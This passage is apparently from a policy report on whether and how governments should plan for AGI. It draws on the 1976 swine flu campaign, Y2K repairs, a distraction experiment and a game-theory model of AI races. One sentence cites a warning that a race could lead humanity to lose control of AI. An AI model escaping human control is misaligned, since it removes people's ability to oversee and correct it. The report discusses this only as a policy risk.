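| Track what AI can do and how people use it | Yes | Yes |
| Change policy because a company announces AGI | No | No |
| Build emergency payments for very large job losses | Little reason to, if change takes decades | At least the slow parts, such as laws and records |
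| Encourage firms to adopt AI | Yes, with careful testing | Only after checking what happens if job losses come quickly |
| Restrict who can obtain powerful models | Generally no | Draft the powers, and decide later |

Narayanan and Kapoor agree closely with scenario planners about tracking. They plan to turn HAL, their project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that would show when agents pass the thresholds for large effects in a particular field. A scenario planner would call these thresholds signposts. Narayanan and Kapoor are also working with the *AI 2027* team on a statement of what they agree on, and think it is more important to find common ground on policy than to agree about the future.

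They differ most over adoption. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, sums up the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." If workers have decades to adjust, a subsidy for firms that adopt AI could raise incomes with little harm. In "Rapid replacement", the same subsidy would speed up the job losses and leave the ministry even less time to build a benefit system. A scenario planner might still support the subsidy, but would want the law to end it automatically if office jobs fell too fast.

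*AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of the original essay, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful models in few hands. They fear that nonproliferation would concentrate power and create single points of failure. This is a strong reason not to impose limits on access because of a scenario alone, but a weaker reason not to draft them, since evidence of a specific danger might later justify a narrow restriction.

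Resilience against visible harms works when an institution can respond faster than the harm grows, but badly when the response takes years, as it does for a new benefit system. Someone also has to decide which shocks the institution should withstand. A labour ministry that prepared only for familiar kinds of unemployment might never ask whether it could pay people with no employment record. Working through a scenario would lead it to consider that question, even if AGI never came.

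Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, especially if recursive self-improvement happens. A government that shares their view could reasonably spend most of its money on resilience. But because that view could be entirely wrong, the government should also have a short written plan for what to do if AI begins to change faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

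## The objection that planning for AGI is wasteful or harmful

A critic can accept that AGI is possible and could do great harm, and still think leaders should spend their time on other things. Officials who write AGI scenarios could instead be dealing with the harm AI does today. Governments have also spent large sums preparing for threats that never came. And a plan can make matters worse if it produces bad rules or persuades a rival state that a race has begun.

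### What planning costs

The main resource an exercise uses directly is people's time. A two-hour RAND game with 16 players takes 32 person-hours, less than one person's working week. The scenario day of the IMF's workshop took about 50 person-days. Writing the scenarios and reports probably took longer. A permanent unit costs more, but if each official costs a ministry £100,000 a year, a unit of three still costs only £300,000.

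These sums understate the burden of planning where few people have the right skills. Suppose a labour ministry has five staff who understand AI, and two of them spend a year on AGI scenarios. The salary bill stays the same, but the ministry loses 40 percent of its capacity to check the AI it already uses. If a program that screens benefit claims wrongly rejects 2,000 disabled people before anyone examines it, those rejections are part of the harm done by the scenario work.

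Planning for one emergency can also displace planning for another, as when British officials put pandemic work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. An AGI planning unit could similarly take planners away from preparing for floods and power cuts.

Defenders of AGI planning reply that much of the work also helps with present problems. That is true of testing AI systems, but much less true of writing about the end of paid work. A ministry can keep track of what this planning displaces by asking each year what its AGI planners would otherwise have done.

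### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Some critics claim more broadly that warnings about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

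One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

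| Effect of the catastrophe headlines on ratings | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36* (second) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42* (second) | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.*

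The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one. People in all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

These results are evidence against the idea that fear of one danger pushes out fear of another, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a minister with £10 million can't spend all of it on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, makes a similar distinction.

 

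The review treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. Attention to AI's present harms has not fallen, and in some cases it has grown alongside talk of extinction. But both could have grown because AI became a bigger subject. The harm done by a distraction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If regulators with an AGI unit resolved 10 percent more complaints about AI than before, while similar regulators without one resolved 30 percent more, the unit may have been a distraction even though both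 groups resolved more complaints.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a new influenza virus, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, spread among more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed that the government offer a vaccine to every American. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes the memo that made the case. The memo used the argument from unequal costs, saying that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

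President Ford agreed, and Congress provided $135 million. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the government's health secretary, vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had found cases among them of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses and occasionally kills. The pandemic never came. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number of Guillain-Barré cases at 450 among 45 million people, or one in 100,000, though some of those patients would have developed the syndrome anyway.

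One of the government's advisers, Stallones, later explained the committee's reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg as a grid of four cases. The committee saw avoidable harm in only one of them:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaccinate everyone** | People protected | No harm to health |
| **Do nothing** | Avoidable deaths | No harm to health |

The top right cell was wrong, because a vaccine given to tens of millions of people can injure some of them. Almost every expert also told Sencer that the right column, no pandemic, was the more likely one, but Neustadt and Fineberg think that thinking about the worst case kept him from considering what the campaign would do if there was no pandemic.

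They also criticise him for combining the decision to order the vaccine with the decision to inject people. The government had about two weeks to place the order, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. It could have decided later whether to inject anyone. In this report's terms, ordering the vaccine was preparing and injecting it was acting. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the injections wait for a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

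Sencer and Millar, who both helped run the campaign, reply that the disease might have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. They conclude that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. Sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared. Nobody tested that claim, so stockpiling the vaccine would have carried some risk, but it would still have kept much of the protection while avoiding the injuries.

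More planning might have reduced the waste. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries, and children turned out to need more than one dose. A senior health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that a one-day meeting to list what could go wrong would have caught many of the problems. The campaign is therefore a better argument against acting early on AGI than against planning for it.

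### The year 2000 repairs

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) estimates that the United States spent $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion in the federal government. Slate puts worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion. When the date came, there were hundreds of faults but no serious disruption.

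The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. A House subcommittee agreed, but Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that the subcommittee had not investigated whether any money was wasted. The subcommittee inferred that the work was needed because private companies had also spent heavily. That is weak evidence, since companies can copy one another's mistakes or spend money to avoid lawsuits.

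Countries that did much less to prepare for Y2K also had few problems. Nextgov (1999) reports that Russia's defence ministry decided not to check its programs line by line because it lacked time. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), a defence of the repairs, argues that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. The Senate Special Committee adds that late starters learned from the countries ahead of them and many turned their computers' clocks back.

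New Year 2000 may have been quiet because the repairs prevented disaster or because the danger was small. Comparing countries can't show which explanation is right, because the countries that spent the most also had the most to lose. Comparing similar systems would have been better. Suppose a government had 1,000 payroll programs, repaired 900 and ran copies of the other 100 with the clock set to 2000. If 30 of the 100 failed, the repairs probably prevented about 270 failures. If only one failed, the repairs probably prevented about nine, and most of the work was unnecessary.

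Engineers did some of this testing, but late. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into other equipment to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. By then organisations had little time left to cut back.

The 1976 swine flu vaccinations turned out to be unnecessary. About four in five Americans never had the vaccine, and they didn't catch the disease either, so the campaign can't have been what stopped it. But the decision in March to order the vaccine may still have been reasonable, because nobody knew then what the virus would do.

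AGI planners face both difficulties without the fixed date that the programmers had. If a government protects its networks against AI agents and no attack succeeds, critics will call the money wasted and officials will disagree. The government can prepare for that argument by protecting half of its agencies first and paying testers to attack both halves. If the testers break into both halves equally often, the protection isn't working.

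### Rules, emergency powers and interested companies

Planning may also do harm by producing rules too soon. A rule meant to control the leading AI companies may protect them from start-ups, which find it harder to comply. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of an AGI race justify aggressive investment and let private companies shape policy to entrench their control. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed.

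Companies gain from the belief that AGI is near because it attracts investors and makes the companies look too important for a government to obstruct. They can also influence the measurements that planners rely on. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a substantially different one.

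The defenders' best answer is that a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress have been only a little too optimistic, and a planner can use them without letting the companies write the rules. A ministry could disclose every meeting it holds with AI companies about its scenarios, and use tests that no AI company has paid for or seen. It could also limit a rule to the developers of the most powerful models, so that start-ups using those models don't have to comply.

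Emergency powers are another danger of planning. In a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. A plan that called for such a response could give officials an excuse to avoid Congress or the courts.

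Refusing to plan doesn't remove this danger, because a government with no draft will write one in a panic. Publishing a draft in advance gives legislators and civil liberties groups years to find its faults. The draft should name the emergency it covers, require a vote before anyone uses the powers, and end them within weeks unless the legislature renews them. The limits on the powers can be public even if some security details have to stay secret.

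### Scenarios that speed up a race

Forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip makers adopted it as a shared timetable, and Gordon Moore said it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because any company that failed to keep pace would fall behind its competitors. Forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer, while forecasts of late AGI may discourage investment or make governments complacent.

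The effect is most dangerous between rival states. In 2024 an American congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race could lead states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. It also describes the risk of a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself look to the other like preparations for attack.

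*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for racing, one of which is that somebody else is racing or likely to start. It also points out that losing would be much less frightening if AGI brought no decisive strategic advantage. Scenarios can make a government surer of both the rival and the advantage without any new evidence. Suppose two countries each value the possible outcomes as follows, in invented units:

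| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

If two countries each get 4 when both hold back and 1 when both race, and a country that races alone gets 3 while the other gets 0, the best choice depends on *q*, the chance that the other country races. Holding back is worth 4 − 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3 − 2*q*, so racing is better when *q* is above 50 percent. If a vivid scenario raises each government's estimate of *q* from 40 to 60 percent, both will race and get 1 instead of 4. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each would race whatever it expected the other to do, so exaggerating the prize is even more harmful than exaggerating the rival's intentions.

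*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States plan for stability instead of trying to win the AI race or restrict the pace of AI. The strategy would make the American AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

In a September podcast from RAND (2026), Mueller explained that "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s, both had weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither had to react instantly in a crisis. Mueller and Frelinger compare the approach of AGI to running unmapped rapids, where the government has little control over the current and staying afloat matters more than speed.

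In the example above, a resilient country might lose less by holding back while its rival races. If that outcome is worth 2 instead of 0, holding back is worth 4 − 2*q*, which beats racing at every value of *q*, so the country no longer needs to know what its rival is doing to choose.

The case for building resilience depends on resilience being possible. If AGI gave one state overwhelming power overnight, better-protected data centres would not help much. Nobody knows what kind of AGI threat they would have to survive, whereas military planners in the 1960s knew which weapons they faced. New defences can also look like preparations for attack, which would bring back the security dilemma. Frelinger told RAND that the transition may last much longer than some people imagine. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* bases its strategy on a similar assumption, that change will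 come in many uneven steps. Both proposals are weaker if the change is sudden.

Governments can't prevent the self-fulfilling effect by refusing to write scenarios, since companies, think tanks and rival states will write their own. But they can include a scenario in which nobody gains a decisive lead and another in which the rival isn't racing. Before publishing a scenario about a race, they should also consider how the rival's government would interpret it.

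### Plans that take the place of action

A minister can benefit from a strategy that nobody carries out, because she can point to it when a journalist asks what she has done about AI. A company that wants to avoid a rule on today's chatbots can call for a commission on AGI instead. Most of the recommendations from Britain's largest pandemic exercise were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

It is hard to show that the plan caused the inaction, because ministers without one might have done less. But officials can make it harder for ministers to use a plan as an excuse for inaction. They can publish each recommendation with the name of the person responsible, a deadline and an answer of done, late or refused, with reasons for any refusal. They can also wait to hold a new exercise until every recommendation from the last one has an answer, which would stop a ministry from collecting reports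 it doesn't intend to use.

### Keeping planning cheap and honest

The labour ministry could limit its AGI planning to two officials and £250,000 a year. Anything larger, such as a payment system, would need a separate justification and budget, so that approving a study does not also approve its recommendations.

The unit should also have an end date, because staff whose jobs depend on AGI being close will otherwise find it difficult to report that it isn't. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 began work in April 1998 and closed on 29 February 2000, as its charter required. The arrival date of AGI is unknown, so the ministry could close its unit after three years unless the minister publishes reasons to renew it.

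Every proposal should include an account of the good and harm it would do if AGI never came. The advisers of 1976 misjudged what their plan would do if the event they were preparing for never happened. Without AGI, a register of residents might still speed up help in a recession, while a tax on automation might lower investment for years.

Outside critics can check that answer. Neustadt and Fineberg found that panels of influenza specialists tended to think alike and oversell their conclusions, and wanted other scientists to examine the reasoning. Sarma and colleagues received comments on their report about AGI forecasts from both Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who disagree about almost everything that matters to it. The ministry could pay one critic from each side, exclude anyone with a financial stake in an AI company, and print the critics' objections beside its own conclusions.

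The ministry should publish in advance what evidence would lead it to expand or cut back its planning. An adviser, Alexander, asked Sencer, in effect, what evidence would make the government change course, and to what. Alexander got no answer, and when Ford had to decide that summer whether to continue, he had no agreed grounds for stopping. For AGI, the ministry might announce that it will halve the unit if AI's performance on real office work barely improves for two years, and name the outside body that will measure that performance.
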